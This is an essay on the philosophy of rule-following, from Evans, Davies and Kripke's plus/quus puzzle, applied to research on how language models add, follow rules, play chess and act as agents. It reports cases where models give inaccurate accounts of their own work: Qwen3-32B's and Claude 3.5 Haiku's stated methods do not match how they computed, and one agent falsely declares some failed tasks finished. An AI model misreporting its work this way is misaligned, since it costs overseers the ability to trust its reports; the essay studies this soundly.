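The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested looking at how people gain and lose an ability. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences such as "Anna is tall". One speaker might learn the 100 sentences separately, as if from a phrase book, while another learns the 20 words and how to combine them. Both would understand the same sentences, so we couldn't tell them apart by quizzing them on those sentences. But if an injury destroyed the second speaker's grasp of "tall", she would lose ten sentences at once, whereas the phrase-book speaker could lose "Anna is tall" and still understand "Ben is tall".

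Martin Davies turned this idea into a causal test. On his account, a system has *tacit knowledge* of a rule only if one inner state or mechanism is responsible for all the cases the rule covers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the test to two imaginary networks that complete sentences about tourist attractions. Both answer "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The first network handles every prompt about the tower through a shared component, while the second has memorised each prompt separately. Although the networks behave alike, only the first passes Davies's test. Altering its shared component would change all its answers about the tower, whereas altering one memorised link in the second network would change only one answer.

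Experiments of this kind supply the evidence Quine asked for, because they can distinguish between inner mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. They are easier to run on a language model than on a schoolboy.

Davies himself doubted that neural networks could pass this test. He thought that all inputs with the same meaning must share some property that leads them to the common mechanism, but a network's internal pattern for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns are enough, and that language models have similar patterns for words with similar meanings. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited facts stored in a model's weights. One edit changed the model's answers to many differently worded prompts. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also generates text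 in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. It also concerns a single fact about the Eiffel Tower, while a rule such as addition covers an unlimited number of cases. Finding that a model uses one state to answer many differently worded questions about the tower doesn't show that it uses one state to do all its sums.

Some philosophers deny that tacit knowledge is knowledge. A speaker may lack the concepts needed to state the grammatical rule that guides her, and she may be able to use it only for speaking, whereas beliefs can be used for many purposes. Budding sets this dispute aside, but it matters for the refund limit. If the limit shaped an agent's payments but the agent could not use it in planning, the agent could hardly *decide* to break it.

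### Invented words and "goed"

Errors can be evidence that a rule guides someone. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a "wug". She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two". About nine in ten children said "wugs". They could not have been remembering the plural, because Berko had made the word up.

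The children had only part of the adult rule, though. About nine in ten could give the plural of "glass", but only about a third said "tasses" for more than one "tass", an invented word. Most had apparently memorised "glasses" and had a rule that covered "wug" but not words ending in an *s* sound. Without the invented word, Berko would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

Young children say "goed", although the adults around them say "went". This is an error in adult English, but a child who only copied adults would be unlikely to make it. The child seems to be applying a rule, "add *-ed*", to a verb that doesn't follow it. Linguists call this *overregularisation*.

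These errors are less common than their fame suggests. In 1992 Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and others analysed about 11,500 irregular past-tense forms in the speech of 83 children and found a median overregularisation rate of about 2.5%, although some children had much higher rates. They proposed that a child who has learned "went" normally uses it in place of the regular form, but occasionally fails to recall it, and the rule then produces "goed". On this explanation, the error reveals a rule that was not evident in the child's correct speech.

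### The past-tense dispute

David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered a different explanation in 1986. They trained a simple neural network to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense, without programming in any rule. They started with ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added 410 more, mostly regular. The network then began to add regular endings to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and later it recovered. It also produced correct past tenses for many verbs it had never met. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a system can behave as if it had a rule when it has only learned many associations between sounds.

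In 1988 Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the network overregularised because its training had changed abruptly, and that children's experience of verbs doesn't change that way. They also pointed to errors that children don't make, such as giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail". And because the network received only the sound of a verb, it could not distinguish "ring" from "wring", so it could not produce "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other. Pinker and Prince argued that people have a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones.

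"Goed" is good evidence for a rule because the rule predicts exactly that form. "Membled" is evidence against one, since no plausible rule of English would produce it. Counting both simply as wrong answers would hide this difference.

Later networks avoided many of these failures. In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell showed that a newer type of network could learn both regular and irregular verbs almost perfectly. In 2019, Corkery and colleagues found that such networks were less successful at matching what people do with invented verbs, and that the results varied with the network's random starting weights.

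Networks that learn a word's meaning from the words that appear near it raised another possibility. Millière describes Word2Vec, a 2013 system that represents each word as a position in a space with many dimensions. In that space, the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". A single relation therefore covers a regular and an irregular verb, where Pinker and Prince would expect two mechanisms. But all four words were in Word2Vec's training data, so this doesn't show what it would do with a new verb.

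English speakers can turn an adjective into a noun by adding *-ness* or *-ity*. A more recent paper, *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), tested which ending the language model GPT-J preferred for made-up adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive". It compared GPT-J's choices with the predictions of two simpler models, one that used rules and another that used analogies with stored words. The two models predicted GPT-J's choices about equally well for adjectives in *-ish*, which nearly always take *-ness*. Analogy predicted them better for endings such as *-ive*, where English is less consistent. GPT-J's preferences for real words also depended on how often each word had appeared in its training text, which is easier to explain if it stores examples than if it uses only a general rule.

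GPT-J dates from 2021, so this result may not hold for current models. The method still exposes a weakness in tests with invented words. A correct answer to "friquish" or "wug" can't come from memorising that word, but it could come from either a rule or an analogy with familiar words. Either could also explain Berko's results for children.

### Kripke's problem

Pinker and Prince took the rule for granted and asked whether a network had it. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, apply his argument to language models. It goes as follows:

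1. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125.
2. A sceptic suggests that the correct answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus, so your record doesn't show which one you meant.
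4. You might reply that you learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together. But you have also applied the word "count" only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way.
5. So nothing in your past use of "plus" makes 125, and not 5, the answer that agrees with what you meant.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and doubts only that you meant addition by "plus". The number 57 is arbitrary, since everyone has added only finitely many numbers and the sceptic can always choose a larger one.

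The same gap between examples and rules appears in school puzzles. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, ask what comes after 2, 4, 8. The answer is 16 if each number is double the last, but 10 if the rule is to alternately add 2 and 4. They also give a formula that produces 2, 4, 8 and then 7004.

Appealing to *dispositions*, meaning what you would say if someone asked, is a natural answer to the sceptic, but it has trouble accounting for errors. On this view, you meant plus because you were disposed to answer "125" to 68 + 57 even before the question came up. People are also disposed to make errors, however. Suppose a tired man regularly forgets to carry. If he means by "plus" whatever function matches the answers he would give, then his wrong sums are correct answers to some other function, and he can never make an error. Dewhurst accepted a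 similar conclusion about the logic gate whose rule changes when its structure changes, but it is hard to accept about a man who corrects his own sum once he has rested.

Dispositions are also finite. Nobody is disposed to give any answer to a sum whose numbers would take longer than a lifetime to read.

Kripke considered whether a machine could settle what someone means by "plus." Someone might build an adding machine and say, "By 'plus' I mean the function that this machine computes." But wires melt and gears slip, and what the machine would do includes what it would do after they fail. To exclude those outputs, we have to call them malfunctions, and Kripke argued that a machine malfunctions only relative to what its designer meant it to compute. If another designer had wanted the wire to melt at that moment, the same machine would be working correctly. Someone who knew nothing of the machine's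 origin could describe everything it does without learning which outputs were errors.

People set the standard for a language model's sums, but no designer decides what people should mean by "plus". The problem therefore applies to people as much as to models, and arguably more, since the models' standard depends on ours.

### Replies to the sceptic

Some philosophers reply that only dispositions under ideal conditions count, so what a tired man means by "plus" depends on what he would say if he were rested and attentive and had enough time. For very large numbers, he would also need a much bigger memory. Kripke objected that nobody knows what someone with a vastly enlarged brain would say. And if we define ideal conditions as those in which the man would give the correct sum, we have assumed that he means addition, which the reply was supposed to establish.

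Defenders of this reply point out that scientists also describe ideal cases. The gas laws are useful even though they concern a gas that doesn't exist. This weakens the complaint about enlarged brains, but it doesn't settle which idealisation to choose. We could also idealise a man's behaviour by removing everything that stops him from answering "5".

Millière and Rathkopf also mention ideal conditions in their definition of competence, but they avoid this difficulty because they measure competence against a standard the tester has chosen. A tester who chooses addition can ask how well a model adds without determining which rule the model is following.

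Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about whether you meant plus or quus.

Barman and colleagues consider a reply to the sceptic from the mathematical theory of learning. Someone who wants to know whether all the numbers in an endless list are positive can assume that they are, and change her mind if she meets one that isn't. She will change her mind at most once and end up with the right answer, though she may never be able to tell that she has. A learner can therefore reach a conclusion about infinitely many cases. But the reply assumes that "positive" means the same thing for the millionth number as for the first, which is what the sceptic questions.

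We might also look inside the system. If a person or a model were following quus, we would expect to find something that checks whether a number is 57 or more. Not finding it would be good evidence about what the system will do next, so Davies's test can settle many practical disputes about which of two rules a system is following. It doesn't answer Kripke completely, because a physical mechanism that adds can still break. We have to know what the mechanism is meant to do to decide which parts of its behaviour are breakdowns.

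Kripke's own reply, which he found in Wittgenstein, appeals to the community. A teacher will correct a pupil who answers "5" to 68 + 57, and if the pupil keeps giving such answers, people will stop saying that he can add. The answer 125 is correct because of this shared practice, not because of a fact inside the pupil. Ghojogh and Ghojogh explain that Wittgenstein thought the practice had to be public because, if a person's own impression were the only standard, whatever seemed right to him would be right, and the word "right" would have no use.

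The community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether all of us mean quus. And if correctness depends on agreement, it is hard to see how everyone could be wrong at once, though people sometimes seem to have been. Defenders can answer that a community's practice includes ways of checking and revising its answers, so what a majority accepts at one moment doesn't settle what is correct. Barman and colleagues add a limitation that matters more for AI. A shared practice determines which answers count as correct, but it doesn't explain what ability produces them.

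### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman and colleagues treat a model's training data as its finite record of use, and ask what the model does with cases outside it. They further trained six fairly small language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers, which require only more steps of the same procedure. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

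| Model | Longest numbers in training | Sums within that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with place markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The place markers in the last row showed which digits belonged in the same column. They greatly raised the model's accuracy, even though they didn't show how to carry. Other changes to how the models received numbers also helped, but none eliminated the drop in accuracy. One made the last digit of the sum much easier to detect with a probe in Llama-3.2-1B's activations, but the model still failed on longer sums.

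Barman and colleagues tested whether the models only needed to be told the rule. They first tried this with a different task, in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Their prompt told the model to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

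They then supplied a rule for addition that needs only a single-column sum at each step. The model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, remove the digits it had used, and repeat. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, records 2 and carries 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carry to get 11, records 1 and carries 1 again, which gives 112.

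Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. With the rule in its prompt, Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. Without the rule, Qwen3-32B got only 26% of the 35-digit sums right, so the rule did help it with long numbers. The other models usually did better without the rule.

Barman and colleagues also asked for every intermediate step, and Qwen3-32B's steps were mostly wrong even when its answers were right. It removed the used digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right only about half the time, roughly what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. For 55900 + 40560, it gave the correct answer, 96460, even though it had recorded a zero at every step and its final step would have given 100000. Of the 90 five-digit sums it got right, only 24 came with a correct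 set of steps.

Qwen3-32B conformed to addition on most short sums, and its prompt contained the rule, but the steps it wrote were usually not how it reached the answer. Something else in the network must have produced the right sums. Quine's schoolboys could have told us which grammar they had learned, but when Qwen3-32B is asked to write out its procedure, it gives a misleading account of what guides it.

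### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues think people generalize from finite examples through two abilities. *Abstraction* replaces particular numbers or objects with variables. *Recursion* applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output, as in the addition rule. They tested ten open models released in 2024 and 2025 on abstraction, and some of those models on the addition rule.

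The test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school problems. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for \$2 each. The model had to write a formula for her income, $(a-b-c)d$, and then use it on a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for \$17 each. The answer is \$3,485.

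Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly with almost equal accuracy, 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. A test of direct answers alone would not have shown most of the difference between the two models.

The models did much worse with larger numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the original problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score on the second problems fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. The formula was not the main cause of the errors, since Qwen3-32B did about equally badly when it received the large numbers already matched to their variables and solved the problem without writing a formula.

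Other tests compared single steps of a calculation with the whole calculation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 99.6% of single operations right, such as one subtraction or one doubling. When it had to combine up to five operations and give only the final number, it was right 27.5% of the time. With letters in place of numbers, it combined the same operations correctly 83.8% of the time. A model can evidently combine operations into the correct rule and still fail to calculate with it.

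The researchers also gave the models rules from geometry and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether three points lie on a line. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its responses had both a correct answer and a sound derivation. Because each question had only two possible answers, many of the correct ones may have been guesses.

### A different rule, or the right rule badly carried out

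A model whose addition collapses on long numbers might be following a quus-like rule that agrees with addition only on short ones, or it might have the right rule and fail to carry it out. Barman and colleagues expect a system that follows the rule to get gradually worse as numbers get longer, because of limits such as memory, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the system learned something narrower.

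Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right with the rule in its prompt. If its errors were independent and it made them at the same rate per digit on numbers seven times as long, it would get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the 35-digit sums right. It actually got 39%, so an accumulation of small errors could explain most of the decline.

Lucie-7B's drop in accuracy is different because its error rate per digit rose sharply. It was right on 98.6% of the sums within its trained range, which implies that it got at most about one digit in a thousand wrong. On sums one or two digits longer, it was right only 13.6% of the time, which implies about one wrong digit in 16. The procedure doesn't suddenly become harder at 31 digits, so Lucie-7B had evidently not learned a method that works equally well at every length.

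This still doesn't show that Lucie-7B had learned a different rule. Quus gives a definite answer, 5, whenever a number is too large. If the model's wrong answers followed a pattern, such as always leaving out the first digit, that would be evidence of a different rule, just as a child's "goed" is. If they were scattered, it would be more accurate to say that the model follows no particular rule beyond 30 digits. Counting exact matches can't distinguish these two cases, because an answer with one wrong digit gets the same score as nonsense.

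Long numbers might also be hard for a model to represent, apart from the difficulty of adding them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the two. The place markers suggest that lining up the digits was a large part of the problem for Qwen3-0.6B. But the model had the markers from the start of training, so the improvement shows what such a network can learn with them, not what the version without markers already knew.

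Barman and colleagues tested no frontier models and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so these results don't show how well frontier models do long sums when they reason at length. GPT-5 proposed fewer illegal chess moves when it could reason for longer, which gives some reason to expect better arithmetic too. But writing out steps doesn't guarantee improvement. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B for a brief plan and a step-by-step calculation of its own, it got 14% of the 35-digit sums right, fewer than when it gave the answer directly. A model trained to reason at length may use its steps better. An agent with a calculator would have little trouble with such sums, though the calculator would do the adding.

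Barman and colleagues say that success with tools or extra training would be consistent with their argument, because these add structure that finite examples don't provide. But if every success is attributed to added structure, no experiment could count against the argument. People also rely on added structure, since they learn to write numbers in columns and do long sums on paper.

Kripke's problem applies whether or not a system collapses. A model that added perfectly up to a million digits would still have a finite record, and so would a person. Passing the researchers' own tests of abstraction and recursion would not satisfy the sceptic either, because those tests also stop at some length. The collapse in Lucie-7B is evidence about what that model learned, and it would be worth knowing about even without Kripke's problem.

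### Whether an AI system can take part in a practice of correction

If following a rule requires a practice of correction, as Wittgenstein thought, a model that adds perfectly might still not be following a rule. Fenoglio (2026) argues for this conclusion in *Asymmetric Communication*. He holds that, however capable models become, people will still decide whether a model's output is correct and answer for its consequences, and the output will count as a reason or as evidence only if they accept it as such. To be bound by a rule is to have a position among others who can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw what you were entitled to. Testing a system's behaviour can't show that it has such a position, just as testing someone's strength can't show that they are a police officer.

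Training might seem to supply the missing practice. Developers rank a model's answers and adjust its weights to favor the good ones. Like a teacher's corrections, these come from people who already share standards of arithmetic and good advice. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, whom others can keep correcting, with a model that is only tested against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. They describe benchmarks fairly, but their contrast leaves out the rounds of training in which developers respond to new errors.

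User feedback is a weaker form of correction. If a manager tells the shop's agent that €80 is over the limit, it may apologise and reverse the payment, but its weights stay the same. Unless the harness saves a note or the developers use the conversation in later training, the correction is lost when the conversation ends. This is a practical problem for the shop, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent follows no rules. A man who can no longer form new memories may still add correctly, and we can still tell him when he has made an error.

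A harder objection is that correction alone isn't enough for rule-following. Gardeners correct a hedge's growth with shears, but the hedge doesn't follow a rule about its height. Fenoglio, who draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, requires participants to assess one another. Models already mark other models' work for developers, and they can object when a user gets a sum wrong. Fenoglio can reply that these verdicts matter only because people choose to act on them. Sanctions also work differently for an AI agent. A clerk who keeps exceeding the limit may lose wages or a job, but if the shop takes away the agent's access to payments, the shop bears the loss.

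Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the kind of position he describes. One way they might do so resembles how adults treat children. Adults correct a child's "goed" and ask her to explain herself long before she can give reasons or hold anyone else to a rule, and she becomes a participant partly because they treat her as one. But adults do this because they expect her to grow up to answer for what she says. A shop that treated its agent this way would need some reason to expect the same of the agent.

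Fenoglio and Davies can therefore give different verdicts on the same agent without contradicting each other. If one inner state made the agent keep every refund under €50, the agent would have tacit knowledge of the limit by Davies's test, and the manager could expect it to apply the limit to new customers. By Fenoglio's standard, the agent would still have undertaken no commitment to the limit, and the manager would have to answer for its refunds.

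## When a model states a rule and does not apply it

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced how the network calculated it. The model correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had calculated the sum, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the network had used a different one.

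### How language models add

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the tracing, which showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum and favoured answers near 92. The other used only the last digits. It contained a component that became active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and that favoured answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the network could combine the two results without carrying a digit.

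The last-digit component also became active in different kinds of text, for example when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. By Davies's test, this is some evidence that the model tacitly knows a small rule, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, because one inner state handles many cases. The tracing gave no sign that Claude used the carrying rule it stated to compute the sum. A likely reason is that the model learned to add by predicting correct sums and to explain addition by predicting people's explanations, and nothing in its training forced the two to match.

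The researchers did this tracing on a more readable approximation of the network and reported that their methods gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Adding this way works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. That is easy enough for two-digit numbers, but estimating the sum of two thirty-digit numbers that precisely would be nearly as hard as calculating it exactly. A model that relied on this method would do well on short sums and badly on long ones.

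Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" study found something similar in several other language models. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and each raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern. The right answer became the most probable because many neurons raised its probability at once. The models' answers conform to the rules of addition wherever enough patterns overlap, but the study found no single state responsible for all their sums.

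A network can also learn a general method. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained how a very small transformer had learned to add "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. It trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got the others right too. The network represented each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant combining two rotations. To choose an answer $c$ for $a + b$, it in effect gave every candidate the score

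$$\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $k$ takes a handful of values. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With $k=1$ alone, an answer that was wrong by one would still score 0.998, and the other values of $k$ help to separate it from the right one.

This network is guided by a rule in Davies's sense, because one mechanism covers every case, including pairs that weren't in its training data. But it can't state the rule, because it outputs only numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku stated a rule that didn't guide it. Being guided by a rule and stating it can therefore each occur without the other, which favours Chomsky's side of his dispute with Quine.

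The contrast between a bag of heuristics and a general method may be less sharp than it looks. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that some mid-sized language models, including ones that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, also add by combining rotations. Neurons that each respond to a narrow range of results could be parts of such a method. So whether we find "one mechanism" doing the adding may depend on whether we look at single neurons or at what they compute together.

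### Rules that an agent has just learned

The rules of addition appear throughout a model's training text, so it is hard to tell what the model learned from a statement of the rule and what it learned from examples. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using made-up rules. It has 160 tasks, 110 on a computer and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot, and each task has three alternative rules for reaching the same goal. In one task, an agent has to mark a document's title as "[r8] Title", "Title [r8]" or "r8 - Title", depending on the rule. In another, it has to load four coloured blocks into a box in one of three orders. The agent learns the rule from a written description or from a video of someone following it.

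Some of the researchers' tests used a smaller set of 54 tasks. Without the rule, each of the three models they tested completed at most 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky. In one, a model had to open a safe square on each of three Minesweeper boards and happened to choose the first safe square in reading order, as the rule required.

Before the agent acted on each task, the researchers also asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule, in a separate branch of the conversation so the answer couldn't help with the task. With rules taught by video, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but completed only 57.7% of the tasks. On the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and completed 19.6% of the runs (10 of 51).

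A correct answer to a multiple-choice question shows that the model can pick the rule out of a list, which is easier than stating it. Still, the agents that completed tasks usually relied on the rule, since agents rarely completed a task after answering wrong.

The video tests also show how an agent can conform to a rule without being guided by it. On 13 easy computer tasks, four weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time when the situation exactly matched the video. When the researchers changed the items but kept the rule, these models often repeated the actions they had seen, and their success rate fell to 46.2%. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, stayed above 85% in both conditions.

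### How much of the robot gap is about rules

The gap between knowing a rule and applying it looks most dramatic in the robot results, probably mostly because of perception and motor control. The agent has to find objects in camera pictures and move the arms by pressing buttons for direction, distance and angle. In one run, GPT-6 Astra answered the rule question correctly and picked up the right block first. The block didn't settle into its place in the box, and the agent tried several times to grasp it again before giving up and reporting that it couldn't correct the position. A person wearing thick gloves might fail in the same way, and we wouldn't say she had ignored the colour order.

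Two other figures support this reading. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs and wrongly declared the task finished in the other 24%, so it usually registered that something had gone wrong. Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit for steps completed toward the goal, and about 85% of the model's failed robot runs in the main test earned none. If an agent never gets a block into the box, we can't tell whether it would have followed the order.

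A better control would have the robot do the same movements with no unusual rule to follow. If GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 20% of the time when allowed to load four blocks in any order, the rule would explain none of the failures.

The computer tasks give better evidence about how these models apply rules, because clicking and typing are much easier for them. GPT-6 Astra completed 48.6% of the tasks under two of the alternative rules and 75.7% under the third, although the goals and starting situations were the same. Difficulty using the mouse doesn't easily explain that difference. Some rules match what the model would tend to do anyway, or what the screen suggests. For example, when agents had to label problems by difficulty, they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

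GPT-6 Astra completed 37.8% of the computer tasks under all three rules. If its success under each rule had been independent of the others, the figure would have been about 18% (0.486 × 0.486 × 0.757). So some tasks were hard for it whatever the rule, and long workflows also account for part of the gap on the computer.

### Reading the facts and choosing the action

An agent can also break a rule because it misread the situation. The shop's agent might know the €50 limit and still pay €80 because it misread the amount as €30. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tried to separate misreading from choosing badly. They mostly studied fast models that pick an action from a list in a single pass and write no reasoning, and they used the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. In each of 19,663 situations, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such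 as what the agent was carrying, whether its last action had worked, or whether the rules permitted something.

Among the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Accurate systems answer nearly all the factual questions correctly, so most of their errors would follow correct answers even if misreading had no effect on the error rate. The high percentages are therefore not strong evidence that the trouble lies in choosing an action. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94.3% of situations. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of those, and in 29.9% of the situations where it got a fact wrong. Its error rate was therefore almost three times as high when it misread the situation, even though 85% of its errors followed a correct reading.

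The questions must also cover what the decision depends on. Suppose an agent is looking for a mug, and we ask only where it is and what it is holding. In two situations it is in the kitchen with empty hands, but in one of them it has already searched the cupboard. The right action differs, so correct answers to our questions can't determine it. Li, Krishnan and Padman state the requirement formally. Let $S$ be a group of situations in which the factual questions have the same correct answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation $s$. The questions are sufficient for that group if

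$$\bigcap_{s\in S} G(s)\neq\emptyset,$$

which means that at least one action is right in all of them.

They then generated situations that met this requirement. Some models read every fact correctly from the record of events, and chose the right action every time when given only the facts. But their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to go from the record to the action in one step. Adding their own factual answers to the prompt recovered 15 to 28 points. Ordinary code that worked out the action from those answers was right at least 96% of the time.

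In more natural situations, the facts helped much less, and for all but two systems correct answers added at most 7 points. In a simulated household, naming the next sub-goal added 16 points for one fast model, JEV, while no set of facts added more than 5. The model seems to have lacked a plan more than information. The researchers also edited stated policies and found that models read the changes correctly but acted on them in only 22–72% of cases. If a shop lowered its refund limit from €50 to €30, its agent might therefore report the new limit but keep applying the old one.

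### Illegal moves in chess

Illegal moves have become rare among the best models when they can reason and see the board. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, on the leaderboard site chessbenchllm, lists the share of each model's moves that were legal at the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 99.7% over 18 games, a version of Gemini 4 Carbon 99.8% over 13, and Gemini 4 Argon 100% over only 6. Models with little or no reasoning did far worse in some of the site's games from December 2025. GPT-5 mini on its minimal setting forfeited one game on the site after two moves.

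Even a player whose moves are legal 99.7% of the time has an 11% chance of attempting at least one illegal move over 40 moves, if illegal attempts are independent. Experienced players sitting at a board seldom attempt illegal moves, although people do so often enough that the rules of chess include a penalty. On the leaderboard, a second illegal move loses the game, according to chessbenchllm.

The fair comparison depends on what information the model receives. If it receives only a list of the moves, we should compare it with someone playing blindfold chess, who hears the moves and has to remember where the pieces are. Blindfold players who know the rules sometimes try to move through a piece they have forgotten, and we don't conclude that they don't know how a queen moves. The model still has an advantage over them, because the whole list stays in its input. The models on the leaderboard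 receive a diagram of the board with every move, so we can't excuse their errors this way.

*ChessArena* (2025) tested some models both ways. OpenAI's o3 proposed illegal moves 2.1% of the time blindfold and 1.6% with the board, but these figures are hard to compare because the software couldn't read the format of half its answers with the board. Another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, proposed illegal moves 8.7% of the time with the board, and 0.3% when it also had a list of the legal moves. With the list, the model doesn't have to work out which moves are legal, so the lower rate shows that it can choose from a list, not that it can apply the rules itself.

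A follow-up question would help to diagnose an illegal move. After ChatGPT's queen jumped over the knight, Marcus's reader could have asked which piece stood on the square it had jumped. Leaving out the knight would have indicated that ChatGPT had lost track of the position, as a blindfold player might. If ChatGPT had named the knight, that would have indicated that the rule had failed to affect the move. To tell how unusual either failure is, researchers could give the same lists of moves to people of known chess strength and ask them the same questions.

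A model's errors can also be concentrated on one rule among several. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave models the rules of Ludo, a board game in which a piece needs an exact roll to reach the finish. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the roll would have taken a piece past the finish. This suggests that the exact-roll rule had little effect on its moves, even though the rule was in its instructions. The overall rate alone would suggest that the model knows Ludo and is occasionally careless.

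### When the algorithm is in the prompt

If a model fails because it hasn't worked out the right procedure, giving it the procedure should help. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. It collapsed at about the same size when the researchers put a complete algorithm in the prompt.

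They concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them. Barman and colleagues' test with a written rule for addition also suggests this. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models had probably seen the algorithm many times, and including it in the prompt may have added nothing new. Small errors also add up, as they do in long sums. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, will complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time, whether or not the prompt includes the algorithm.

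Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. He later described it as a joke that had gone viral, but two of its points were serious. The first was that solutions for many disks are too long for the models' output limits. The second concerned another of Apple's puzzles, which involves ferrying pairs of people across a river. It has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, but the test had marked models wrong for not solving those versions.

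The point about the river puzzle is correct, but output limits explain only part of the Hanoi result. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. Eight disks need only about 2,600, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already struggling at around that size. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles later in 2025. Once the researchers used only solvable river puzzles, the models they tested easily solved large ones, but the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

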